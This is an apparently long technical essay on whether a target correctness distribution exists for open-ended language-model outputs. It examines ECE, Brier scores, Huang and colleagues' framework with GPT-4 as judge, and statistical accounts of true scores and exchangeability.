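# Whether a target correctness distribution exists for open-ended generation, and what calibration can mean when it does not

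## What calibration measures and what it assumes about correctness

Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. For example, it rains on 60% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain (*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, 2025). In machine learning, the forecaster is a model, and the event is usually that the model's own answer is correct. Calibration matters for large language models because their wrong answers tend to read as fluently as their right ones. Calibrated confidence would help users decide when to check an answer.

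Calibration has a fairly clear meaning when a question has one right answer. Its meaning is much less clear for open-ended generation, where a model writes free text, such as an explanation, a summary, an essay or advice, and many different answers may be acceptable. An essay can be partly right, and two competent readers can grade it differently. Researchers who extend calibration to such text have assumed that each answer still has a definite probability distribution over grades, and that a model's confidence should match that distribution.

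### Right-or-wrong answers

Let Y be 1 when an answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let q be the confidence the model attaches to it. The model is calibrated if, for every value of q,

Pr(Y = 1 | confidence q) = q.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Most of the field uses the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues gave in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They also point out that nobody can check this condition exactly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and a test has a finite number of answers. Evaluators instead group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by group size.

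Take a model that gives twenty answers at two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

Real gaps can be far larger. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. An audit removed 13. The model settled 9 of the remaining 87 (10.3%), but its average stated probability was 61.7%. In the lowest confidence band, it settled under 5% of 42 conjectures, with an average stated probability of 52.5%. In the 80% to 89% band, it settled 37.5% of eight conjectures. The ECE,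 the weighted average of the gaps across all five bands, is 0.513. The top band's gap of 90 percentage points comes from a single conjecture, which the model failed to settle.

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts and their outcomes. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines it on a list of events and a matching list of predictions. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.8 in it is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated on its own, and one failure at 0.90 is little evidence of miscalibration. Two calibrated forecasters can even give the same event different probabilities, such as 60% and 30%, because they group events differently. Calibration alone therefore does not determine the correct probability for any single event or answer.

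An easier way to get a perfect ECE is to give every answer the same probability, the overall share of correct answers, or base rate. In the table above, ten of the twenty answers are right, so a forecaster who says 0.5 for every answer has an ECE of zero. These forecasts are useless for telling good answers from bad. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, make the general point about any system that always outputs the prior probabilities. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that using calibration as a metric can penalise useful forecasting. That happens here, because the model in the table can tell some good answers from bad but has a higher ECE than the base-rate forecaster.

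The conjecture study shows roughly the reverse. The model's stated probabilities were very poorly calibrated, but when a conjecture it settled was compared with one it did not, the settled one had the higher probability about 71% of the time. A mathematician could have used these probabilities to decide which conjectures to try first.

### Scoring the probabilities

Statisticians use proper scoring rules to credit both calibration and the ability to separate good answers from bad. A proper scoring rule penalises probability forecasts so that a forecaster minimises its expected penalty by reporting the probabilities it believes. Some papers, such as *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), flip the sign and treat the score as a reward to maximise. The best-known example is the Brier score, which for a right-or-wrong answer is the squared difference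 between the stated probability that the answer is right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

Suppose a forecaster believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and her penalty is the squared difference between her report and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If she reports 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she reports 0.9 to sound surer, it rises to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Any other departure from 0.7 also raises the expected penalty. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, the honest report would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and a report of 1 would have only 0.30, so she would do best by exaggerating.

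On the twenty answers, the model in the table has an average Brier score of 0.185, compared with 0.25 for the base-rate forecaster. The model scores better despite its worse ECE because its confidence carries information about which answers are right. In the conjecture study, however, the model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would have scored. A constant forecast at the true success rate would have scored about 0.093, but that rate was known only in hindsight.

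Ferrer and Ramos conclude from cases like these that calibration metrics should play no part in judging a system's probabilities, and that developers should use them only to diagnose a fault they mean to fix. This seems right as advice on choosing between two systems. It probably goes too far for a user who sees one number next to one answer and reads it as a frequency, because systematically exaggerated numbers harm that user however well the system ranks its answers.

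An evaluator who has two whole probability distributions can instead compare them using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If a model gives 0.8 to "right" and 0.2 to "wrong" and the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

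Total variation distance requires the true probabilities of the possible outcomes, while the Brier score needs only the outcome that occurred. Ordinary test sets record only a label. The dataset in *Jev thinks "I don't know'', but doesn't say it* (2026) avoids this problem because its makers constructed the questions so that they would know the probabilities. If an evaluator instead substitutes the single observed outcome for the true distribution, total variation distance becomes the absolute difference from the example above and rewards exaggeration in the same way. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, list being a proper scoring rule as one advantage of a measure they build on this distance. That is true only in the loose sense that the distance is smallest when the forecast equals a distribution that is already known.

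### When answers come in degrees

All of this takes Y as given, which assumes that someone or something has decided whether each answer is right or wrong. The evaluator is whatever makes that decision, which could be a person, a panel, a formula, or another language model acting as judge.

Even for short factual answers, the choice of evaluator can change which confidence estimates look better. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports a pilot study in which two language models answered questions from three factual datasets and stated their probability of being right. The researchers then chose rules for adjusting those probabilities, using exact match with a reference answer as the test of correctness. On 141 held-out answers, the chosen rules looked better than the models' unadjusted confidence under exact-match labels but worse under human labels, even though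 the answers and probabilities were the same.

Longer text adds to the trouble. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) notes that the space of possible answers has no bound and that correctness depends on meaning rather than wording. Then there is partial credit. Replace Y with a correctness score, a grade anywhere from 0 to 1, and the phrase "80% confident" splits in two, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, observe:

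- The answer has an 80% chance of being fully right. This puts probability 0.8 on a score of 1 and, if the alternative is a worthless answer, 0.2 on a score of 0.
- The answer is certainly 80% right. This puts all the probability on a score of 0.8.

Both have an average score of 0.8, but the distributions do not overlap. The total variation distance between them is ½ × (0.8 + 0.2 + 1) = 1, the largest possible. They also call for different behaviour, because someone following a recipe of the first kind should look for signs that it is one of the bad ones, while someone following a recipe of the second kind should expect to adjust the seasoning.

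The measured calibration error depends on whether confidence is read as an expected grade or as the probability that an answer is fully right. Suppose ten answers each deserve exactly 0.8 and the model states 0.8 for all of them. The gap between confidence and the average grade is zero, but an evaluator who counts only fully right answers reports a gap of 0.8, because no answer is fully right. Some researchers use the average-grade reading. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), for example, defines the requested confidence as the expected fraction of an instruction's constraints that the answer satisfies, or of test cases that a piece of code passes. This quantity is well defined because someone can count constraints and tests. However, the average is the same for ten answers worth 0.8 each as for eight perfect answers and two worth nothing.

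Huang and colleagues propose that the model give a confidence distribution instead of a single number, with a probability for each possible score of its own answer. The evaluator supplies the distribution that the model's confidence should match.

### Why a grade may be unsettled

A distribution over grades makes sense only if something leaves the grade open. At least four things can do this, and the spread of ratings looks much the same whichever one caused it.

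A question may be ambiguous, so whether an answer is correct can depend on how the reader interprets the question. If someone asks how far it is to the coast and the answer is "two hours", a reader would mark it correct if they took the question to be about time, but wrong if they wanted kilometres. Mathematical problems can be ambiguous too. In the conjecture study, two of the model's solutions were correct for the problem as the researchers had written it down but did not solve the one originally intended, because the write-up had left out a condition. Three more entries had no clear true-or-false statement. Khaitan and colleagues dropped all five, which is reasonable for a list of conjectures but less so for a chatbot whose users often ask ambiguous questions.

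An open-ended question may have several right answers. Asked what to cook with eggs and spinach, a model could suggest an omelette or a quiche. Both are fine, and a grader who fails the quiche because the answer sheet says "omelette" has graded it wrongly. The model's answers can vary even when the grade of each one is settled. *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (Flores, Ernst and Cheung, 2025) points out that a confident model can divide its probability among many valid outputs, so a low probability on any one of them need not indicate doubt. The probabilities of the different answers a model might give form its answer distribution, which is separate from a distribution over grades.

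The grading criterion may be vague. For example, a task asks for a short thank-you note, and the response is 120 words long. Even if everyone agrees on what the task asked for and what the note contains, the same person could judge the note short one day and too long another. Baan and colleagues describe such categories as having fluid boundaries.

Raters may also disagree because their values differ. If a man asks whether to lend his brother money and the model advises against it, a rater who puts family loyalty first will mark the advice down, while one who puts financial prudence first will mark it up. Both have understood the question and the advice, so a longer rubric would settle the disagreement only if it favored one value over the other.

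These cases need different fixes. An evaluator can ask the cook's question again with a more complete answer sheet, or set a word limit for the thank-you note. The question about the brother's loan may have no fix, and the evaluator would then have to decide whose judgement to use.

### The premise, and the decision that comes first

A target correctness distribution gives the probability of each correctness score for one answer, and confidence should match it. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.2 to a score of 0.6, 0.5 to a score of 0.8, and 0.3 to a score of 1. Huang and colleagues state that their framework rests on the premise "that a target correctness distribution exists", but they don't examine that premise.

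When every answer is either right or wrong, assuming that a target distribution exists adds nothing to the usual definition of calibration. Baan and colleagues note that this definition already assumes a settled label, so the target for each answer puts all its probability on 1 or on 0. When grades can stay open, something other than a settled label has to determine the probabilities, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, for each particular answer, which ordinary calibration does not require. There are reasons to doubt that anything determines them independently of the choice of raters and instructions.

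Before collecting any ratings, an evaluator has to say what event the confidence number is about. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) notes that classical theories of forecasting "begin with a declared outcome". With language models, the difficulty arises earlier, in deciding what that outcome should be. For example, "this advice is 80% good" doesn't specify an event. The event could be that a rater drawn at random from a particular panel, using a particular rubric, will give the advice at least four out of five, or that every factual claim in the advice is true. A model could properly state 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second about the same answer.

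## How a target correctness distribution is built and scored

Huang and colleagues published the framework behind the term "target correctness distribution" in November 2024. They tested it on models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which newer systems have since surpassed, so their results provide little evidence of how well current models are calibrated. The results still show how the method behaves and what its target consists of.

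### From one answer to two distributions

A model first answers a question. An evaluator then grades the answer several times from 0 to 5, and dividing each grade by 5 gives a correctness score between 0 and 1. The target correctness distribution is the share of gradings that gave each score:

target probability of score s = gradings that gave s ÷ all gradings.

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the evaluator in most of the experiments. Its prompt contained the question, the answer, a reference answer, a description of each grade and some graded examples, along with a warning that the reference was not the only acceptable answer. The grades cover more than factual accuracy. For example, the rubric for explanations gives the top grade only to those that are also "captivating and memorable".

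Huang and colleagues use two methods to get a confidence distribution from the model that wrote the answer. In self-evaluation, the model grades its own answer ten times, using nearly the same prompt as the evaluator but without the reference answer. The confidence distribution is the proportion of times it gives each grade.

With pairwise self-consistency, the model answers the same question ten times. The researchers test the first answer by scoring its similarity to each of the other nine from 0 to 1. The share of those nine scores at each value gives the confidence distribution. This turns a distribution over answers into a distribution over grades by assuming that an answer is probably about as correct as it is similar to the model's other answers.

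That assumption can fail in both directions. When asked who plays Charlie in the sitcom *It's Always Sunny in Philadelphia*, the model correctly named Charlie Day and added some facts about his career. GPT-4 scored the answer 0.8, but its average confidence was only 0.31, partly because the model's other correct attempts were shorter. One of them left out most of the extra facts and had a similarity of only 0.33. Another question asked who sings "wake me up when it's all over", a line from a song by Avicii. The model answered with a Green Day song that has a similar title and repeated the mistake in most of its other attempts, so the answer had an average confidence of 0.78 despite a score of 0.

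In a made-up case of self-evaluation, the judge grades an answer 4, 4 and 5. The model grades the same answer ten times and gives five 5s, four 4s and one 3.

| Score | Target (judge) | Confidence (model) | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.4 | 0.267 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.167 |

The average scores are nearly the same, at 0.867 for the judge and 0.88 for the model. But the total variation distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.267 + 0.167) = 0.27, because the model puts too much probability on a perfect score and too little on 0.8. This would mislead someone who needs to know whether the answer is flawless, since the model gives that a 50% chance but only one of the three gradings was a 5.

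### Three measures of agreement

Huang and colleagues don't use total variation distance. Their main calibration measure, ECE-M, applies ordinary ECE to each score separately and then averages the results, with more weight on common scores:

ECE(s) = average over answers of | Pr(Y = s | cₛ) − cₛ |

ECE-M = sum over all scores s of Pr(Y = s) × ECE(s)

Y is the answer's correctness score, and cₛ is the confidence the model puts on score s. For example, if the model is calibrated at a confidence of 0.4 for a score of 0.8, then 40% of the grades given to answers with that confidence will be 0.8.

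ECE-M pools many answers, so it doesn't compare the predicted and target distributions for any single answer. With enough answers, it can be estimated from one grade per answer. Suppose half of a model's answers always get a 4 and the other half always get a 5, and the model predicts a 50% chance of each grade for every answer. Its ECE-M is zero, although its total variation distance from the target is 0.5 on every answer. A low ECE-M is therefore not evidence that each answer has its own target distribution.

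ECE-M also doesn't account for the distance between scores, so when the grade is 5, confidence on a 4 counts the same as confidence on a 1. The researchers therefore add the correlation of expected scores. An expected score is the sum of each score times its probability, which gives 0.88 and 0.867 in the example above. They calculate both expected scores for every answer and correlate them across the dataset, which shows whether the model predicts higher scores for its better answers.

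Selective F1 measures whether the confidence distribution helps to pick out good answers. It needs a quality threshold, such as 0.8, and a confidence threshold:

- The model selects an answer if it puts enough probability on scores at or above the quality threshold.
- An answer is good if its expected target score reaches the quality threshold.
- Precision P is the share of selected answers that are good, and recall R is the share of good answers that the model selects.
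- Selective F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

In the worked example, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to scores of at least 0.8, and the judge's average of 0.867 makes the answer good, so selecting it would be a success. But the definition of a good answer uses only the average of the target distribution. If the judge had given 5, 5 and 1, the average would be 0.73 and the answer would count as bad, even though two of the three gradings were above 0.8. A model that gave the answer a two-in-three chance of reaching 0.8 would have been exactly right, but selecting the answer would still count as an error.

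### The experiments

Huang and colleagues tested five models on 100 news articles and 500 questions from each of three question-answering datasets. The models were Llama-2-13b, Llama-2-70b, Vicuna-13b, Llama-3-8b and GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Dataset | Task | Source of the target | What self-consistency compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Long answers to ambiguous factual questions | GPT-4, three gradings | Factual claims |
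| QAMPARI | Lists of names, 13 on average in the reference | A formula | Names |
| ELI5 | Simple explanations, from a Reddit forum | GPT-4, three gradings | Overall similarity, as scored by a language model |
| CNN/DailyMail | News summaries | GPT-4, one grading | Sentences |

The results below are averages over the five models. Lower is better for ECE-M, and higher is better for the other two measures. The likelihood baseline is an older approach that takes confidence from the probability the model assigns to the text of its answer.

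| Dataset | Source of confidence | ECE-M | Correlation | Selective F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Likelihood baseline | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| ASQA | Self-evaluation | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| ASQA | Self-consistency | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| QAMPARI | Likelihood baseline | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| QAMPARI | Self-evaluation | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| QAMPARI | Self-consistency | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
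| ELI5 | Likelihood baseline | 0.30 | −0.12 | 0.00 |
| ELI5 | Self-evaluation | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| ELI5 | Self-consistency | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Likelihood baseline | 0.77 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Self-evaluation | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Self-consistency | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.90 |

Any particular long text has a tiny probability, so the likelihood baseline assigns nearly all its confidence to a score of 0 for every answer. It can't rank ASQA answers at all, yet its ECE-M on that dataset is slightly better than that of self-evaluation.

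Most of the difference between the baseline's two results probably comes from how concentrated the grades are. Suppose the grades are spread evenly over the six possible scores and the model always puts all its confidence on 0. It is off by 5/6 at score 0 and by 1/6 at each of the other five. Each score has a weight of 1/6, so ECE-M is 1/6 × (5/6 + 5/6) = 0.28. If 87% of answers score 0.8 and the rest score 0.6, the same forecast gets 0.87² + 0.13² = 0.77. These values are close to the baseline's results on ASQA and CNN/DailyMail, respectively. An ECE-M of 0.28 is not a good result when grades are spread out, since a model can get it by making the same forecast for every answer.

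Huang and colleagues recognise that the baseline's ECE-M is misleading and recommend reading the three measures together. That exposes the problem in this case, but selective F1 has a similar weakness. If about 87% of the summaries reach the threshold of 0.8, as the baseline's ECE-M suggests, then accepting every summary gives a precision of 0.87, a recall of 1 and a selective F1 of about 0.93. The scores of 0.90 and 0.92 on CNN/DailyMail therefore don't show that the models can tell good summaries from bad ones.

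The same problem weakens the claim that larger models are not necessarily better calibrated. On ASQA, with self-consistency, GPT-3.5-turbo had an ECE-M of 0.27 and Llama-3-8b had 0.14, but their average correctness scores were 0.73 and 0.55, so their grades were distributed differently. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* documents a related confound for ordinary ECE, which is lower for the more accurate of two equally overconfident models. In its comparisons at matched accuracy, the model that had looked better calibrated often came out worse. GPT-3.5-turbo also had a lower correlation on ASQA than Llama-3-8b (0.31 against 0.53), which gives the claim some independent support, though correlation also tends to fall when grades vary less.

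Self-consistency clearly beat self-evaluation on the two factual datasets. On the two more open-ended ones, its correlations were lower (0.25 for ELI5 and 0.16 for CNN/DailyMail) and slightly below those of self-evaluation. Huang and colleagues suggest that agreement between answers is easier to measure when the answers consist of facts. Another likely reason is that good answers to an open question can differ, and *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) finds that most methods report less confidence as the number of correct answers grows. But the experiment's design could also explain the difference. The similarity measure and the source of the target varied across the four datasets, and nearly all the summaries seem to have received the same grade, which leaves little for any method to rank.

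One comparison isolates the effect of keeping a whole distribution. Both versions measure similarity by word overlap, but one keeps the separate similarity scores and the other averages them into one number. On ASQA, keeping them separate lowered ECE-M from 0.36 to 0.29 and raised selective F1 from 0.05 to 0.34. The gain in ECE-M is real but modest. The gain in selective F1 comes partly from the selection rule, which uses the probability of scores above 0.8. An average similarity of 0.5, for example, puts no probability there, so the rule rejects the answer. Both versions have the same correlation with the target (0.27), so the average ranks answers equally well and would probably do better with its own cutoff.

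### What the target measures

A target distribution needs several possible grades for the same answer, and half of the datasets could not provide them. QAMPARI's formula always gives the same answer the same score. It compares a model's list with a reference list and gives full credit for coverage once five names match. One question asked for the towns in the Philippine province of Basilan, and the model listed seven places. Five matched, so precision was 5/7 and the final score was 0.83, which the researchers rounded to 0.8. The arithmetic implies that the formula rejected "Isabela" because the reference list has "Isabela City". The target puts all its probability on 0.8 and does not reflect any doubt about whether "Isabela" should count.

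Each summary was graded only once, to save computation, because most scores were close to 0.8. The summaries' targets therefore also put all the probability on one score. For the remaining datasets, ASQA and ELI5, GPT-4 graded each answer three times. In all four ASQA examples that Huang and colleagues print, the three gradings agree, so those targets are single scores too. Four examples are too few to show how often this happened.

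To check GPT-4's grading, the researchers had three annotators grade 75 answers from ASQA and 75 from ELI5, then averaged the three grades for each answer. GPT-4's scores correlated with these averages at 0.76 on ASQA and 0.72 on ELI5, compared with 0.48 and 0.43 for the automatic metrics designed for those datasets. So GPT-4 was a reasonable stand-in for the average human grade. But averaging removed the disagreement between the annotators, so this check couldn't show whether the spread of GPT-4's grades resembles the spread of human ones. The annotators agreed less on ELI5 than on ASQA, which the researchers take as further evidence that correctness should be a distribution. This disagreement does suggest that a single grade leaves something out, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4's three gradings capture what is missing.

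Three gradings are also very few. Suppose GPT-4 would give an answer a 4 half the time and a 5 half the time, and the model's confidence distribution matches this exactly. Three gradings will all agree a quarter of the time, which makes the total variation distance 0.5. Otherwise they split two to one, and the distance is 0.17. The average distance is 0.25 even though the model is exactly right, so the distance of 0.27 in the worked example could easily be noise. With a single grading, the distance would always be 0.5.

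More gradings would fix the noise, but they would only measure more precisely how much GPT-4 varies from one run to the next. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes this quantity as "what changes if you re-run the same evaluation". It varies because language models choose their words partly at random, which an experimenter can adjust with a setting. If a judge model has one fixed view of what makes a good explanation, a thousand gradings will repeat that view with small variations and won't provide a second opinion.

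The variation might still be informative if a judge model's grades varied most on the answers people disagree about. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this on 1,000 responses that several people had graded on five attributes. It took the probability of each grade directly from the judge model, which avoids the noise of estimating it from a few samples. For GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, the rank correlation between the spread of its grades and the spread of human grades was 0.36 for correctness, 0.32 for coherence and 0.24 for helpfulness. There was no correlation for complexity or verbosity. GPT-4o's full distribution was somewhat closer to the human distribution than its most likely grade was. A judge model's uncertainty therefore carries some information about human disagreement, but much too little to substitute for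 it.

Wang and colleagues also found that the spread depends on how the prompt is written. On one benchmark, asking GPT-4o to explain its reasoning before giving a score cut the average standard deviation of its scores from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the answers and people's opinions of them had not changed. In Huang and colleagues' prompt, the score comes before the explanation. Reversing the order would probably have narrowed their targets and changed the calibration results for the same models.

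Scores vary more between judge models than between runs of the same judge. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public-sector tasks, the standard deviation was about 0.05 across ten runs of one judge model and between 0.10 and 0.22 across three judge models. A target built from repeated runs of one judge leaves out this larger source of variation.

Errors in the target can also do practical harm when developers use it to adjust a model's confidence. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, the exact-match rules were too strict, which made the adjusted confidence too low. As a result, a system that accepted only answers with confidence above 0.5 accepted 28.4 fewer correct answers per 100 and rejected only 2.8 more wrong ones.

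Huang and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their limitations section, where they write that people may agree less as tasks become more subjective, and that both GPT-4 and human annotators will then struggle to capture the wider target distribution. They say this difficulty "lies beyond the purview of our project" and assume the target exists. That is a fair scope for a paper about measurement, but they treat the problem as one of estimating a wide distribution accurately, and their experiments would look the same if no such distribution existed beyond GPT-4's own habits.

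Their results support a narrower claim. For a fixed version of GPT-4 with a fixed prompt and reference answer, there is a definite probability that it will give a particular answer a 4. ECE-M measures how closely a model's confidence matches that probability across many answers. On ASQA and ELI5, "calibrated" therefore means that the model predicts GPT-4's grades well. How useful this is to a user depends on how much the user cares about those grades.

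### How later work has treated the target

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly simplified the target or replaced it. Flores and colleagues keep graded quality but ask only that confidence rise with it, which they measure by rank correlation. This needs no distribution over grades, but it doesn't test whether the confidence values themselves are correct. A model whose confidence is always half what it should be has the same rank correlation as a calibrated one. They accept that this falls short of calibration and call for metrics that capture calibration when outcomes are continuous.

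Other researchers evaluate answers that are either right or wrong. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* samples several answers from a model, groups those with the same meaning, and uses each group's share of the samples as the confidence in that answer. If seven of ten samples are "Paris", the confidence in Paris is 0.7. This resembles pairwise self-consistency, but the shares are probabilities of different answers rather than similarity scores that have to be read as grades. The method suits questions with short factual answers. It is harder to apply to essays, because ten sampled essays may fall into ten groups.

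*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also treats each answer as right or wrong but represents confidence as a distribution. Unlike in the 2024 framework, the spread comes from differences in how readers interpret the confidence a text expresses. For example, "this is probably the cause" might suggest 60% to one reader and 85% to another. A wide distribution means the wording is unclear to readers, regardless of the answer's quality.

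*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) comes closest to supplying the missing target. It trains judge models to reproduce the distribution of human annotators' ratings, because a single verdict discards their disagreement. Such a judge could replace GPT-4 in the framework without changing the formulas. The target would then describe a group of people, and its quality would depend on who they were and how many rated each item.

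The field has not settled on any of these approaches. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write that calibration has no consensus definition for open-ended generation, where its two inputs, confidence and correctness, also lack clear definitions. They found no calibration results in the public reports for any of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, even for tasks with right-or-wrong answers. They recommend reporting calibration now wherever a task has a yes-or-no test of correctness, or a standard threshold that produces one, while research on free-form text continues. A threshold makes the usual metrics applicable to an essay but, as they note, discards the differences in quality that partial credit was meant to record.

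## In what sense such a distribution exists

A statement such as "this answer has a 50% chance of scoring 0.8" needs something to make it true or false. Huang and colleagues assume that every answer has a target correctness distribution that does this. A forecast of rain is tested against the weather, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, but an answer has no grade until someone grades it, and the grade may depend on the grader.

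Statisticians and psychologists have argued for more than a century about similar numbers, such as exam marks and a patient's risk of dying. Their work suggests four accounts of what the distribution could be. It could be the share of an actual group of raters who give each grade. It could be how often each grade would occur if the answer were regraded forever. It could follow from treating raters as interchangeable. Or there may be no true distribution, only numbers that evaluators construct by choosing data and methods.

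The advice against lending money to a brother is a useful test case because competent people can disagree about it. Suppose raters grade the advice from 0 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counts as approval.

### A share of a named group

Ten financial counsellors grade the advice and seven approve, so the share who approve is 0.7. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, calls this kind of share an enumerative probability because anyone can find it by counting, and it exists in the ordinary sense. It becomes a chance if the evaluator picks one of the ten at random, since the probability of picking someone who approves is then 0.7.

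Dawid recounts a street survey in which several people in New York and Berlin took "a 30% chance of rain" to mean that three in ten meteorologists expect rain. They were wrong, because meteorologists' opinions don't cause rain. The 0.7 for the loan advice, however, does count opinions, in this case those of ten counsellors, so a user would be wrong to read it as a 70% chance that the advice is good.

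Another advantage of a counted share is that a model can learn it. Kim (2024), in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, proves that, under certain assumptions, machines can learn true objective probabilities only if they can observe them directly, which roughly means calculating them as frequencies in the true population. A panel that grades every answer provides such frequencies. The theorem's support is weaker than it sounds because Kim counts a machine as having learned only if it is right most of the time and also has assurance that it is right. Still, the theorem is a reason to prefer a target that someone can count over one that nobody can observe.

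This account has some practical problems. A small panel gives coarse targets, since the share of three raters who approve can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The panel also grades only a test set, while users mostly read answers that nobody has graded. For those answers, the target is the share of the panel that would approve if asked. This target is only mildly hypothetical, because the evaluator could ask them.

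The harder problem is that the same counsellor might give the advice a 4 on Monday and a 3 on Thursday. The share of counsellors who approve then has no single value unless the evaluator specifies when they grade the advice, or counts gradings instead of people.

### The score from endless regrading

Psychologists who design tests normally handle this kind of wavering by averaging it out. Borsboom (2009), in *True scores*, traces the idea to 1888, when Francis Edgeworth proposed treating "the mean judgement of competent critics as the true judgment". His main example was the marking of student essays, so he was already dealing with open-ended answers. In *Problems in Probabilities*, Edgeworth also described his estimates of how far the results of competitive examinations depended on which of several equally competent examiners happened to mark the work.

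Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick gave the theory its best-known form in 1968, under the name classical test theory. It has two definitions:

true score = expected value of the observed score over repetitions

error = observed score − true score

If a rater regraded the loan advice forever and gave it a 3 half the time and a 4 half the time, the true score would be 3.5 and every grade would be off by half a point. Keeping all the hypothetical grades, instead of only their average, gives the kind of distribution Huang and colleagues need.

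People can't regrade an answer indefinitely, and if they tried, they would remember their earlier grades. Lord and Novick avoided this problem with a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, erases his memory of the question, and asks him again, many times. The share of favourable replies is the probability that Mr Brown gives one.

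Borsboom objects that this makes the true score exist by definition, and he opens his chapter with Philip Levy's remark that "nothing, not even real data, can contradict classical test theory". Borsboom contrasts this with astronomy, where the method began. An astronomer who averages many measurements of a planet's position assumes that the errors cancel out, which can be false, for example if the telescope is bent. Lord and Novick instead define the true score as the average, so the errors cancel out whatever the test is like.

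So the true score always exists, but an evaluator learns very little from that. Each essay has a true score even when the rater grades by handwriting. Borsboom also argues that a true score applies only to the test that defines it. This means that a new rubric brings a new true score, and the theory cannot express the idea that both rubrics measure the same quality.

A judge model can grade the same answer repeatedly with no memory of its earlier grades, so GPT-4's grades for an answer have definite probabilities once the model and prompt are fixed. Human raters can't regrade an answer endlessly in this way. Borsboom's objection applies in both cases, because being able to repeat a grading doesn't show that the grade measures quality.

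Edgeworth's version averages over critics, so it also includes the disagreement between raters that regrading by a single rater leaves out. But it requires deciding who counts as a competent critic.

### Raters treated as interchangeable

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti found a way to get a frequency without assuming identical raters or erasing anyone's memory. His approach starts with an evaluator who has no information that distinguishes one rater from another. She should consider "approve, approve, reject" and "reject, approve, approve" equally likely, because only the number of approvals matters. Statisticians call such beliefs exchangeable.

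In 1937, de Finetti proved that anyone with exchangeable beliefs about an endless sequence of yes-or-no outcomes is also committed to two further beliefs, which Dawid sets out in terms of coin tosses. Applied to raters, they are:

- As more raters grade the answer, the share who approve will settle down to some limit, p.
- If the evaluator somehow learned p, she would treat each rater's verdict as independent of the others, with a probability p of approval.

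When there are six possible grades instead of two verdicts, the limit is a list of six shares, one for each grade. This list has the form of a target correctness distribution.

The raters can differ a great deal. In Dawid's example, students vary in ability, but someone who can't tell the bright ones from the weak ones can still treat their exam results as exchangeable. However, the theorem only derives one belief from another. It gives an evaluator no evidence that her raters really are interchangeable, and if she learns more about them, she may no longer be able to treat them that way.

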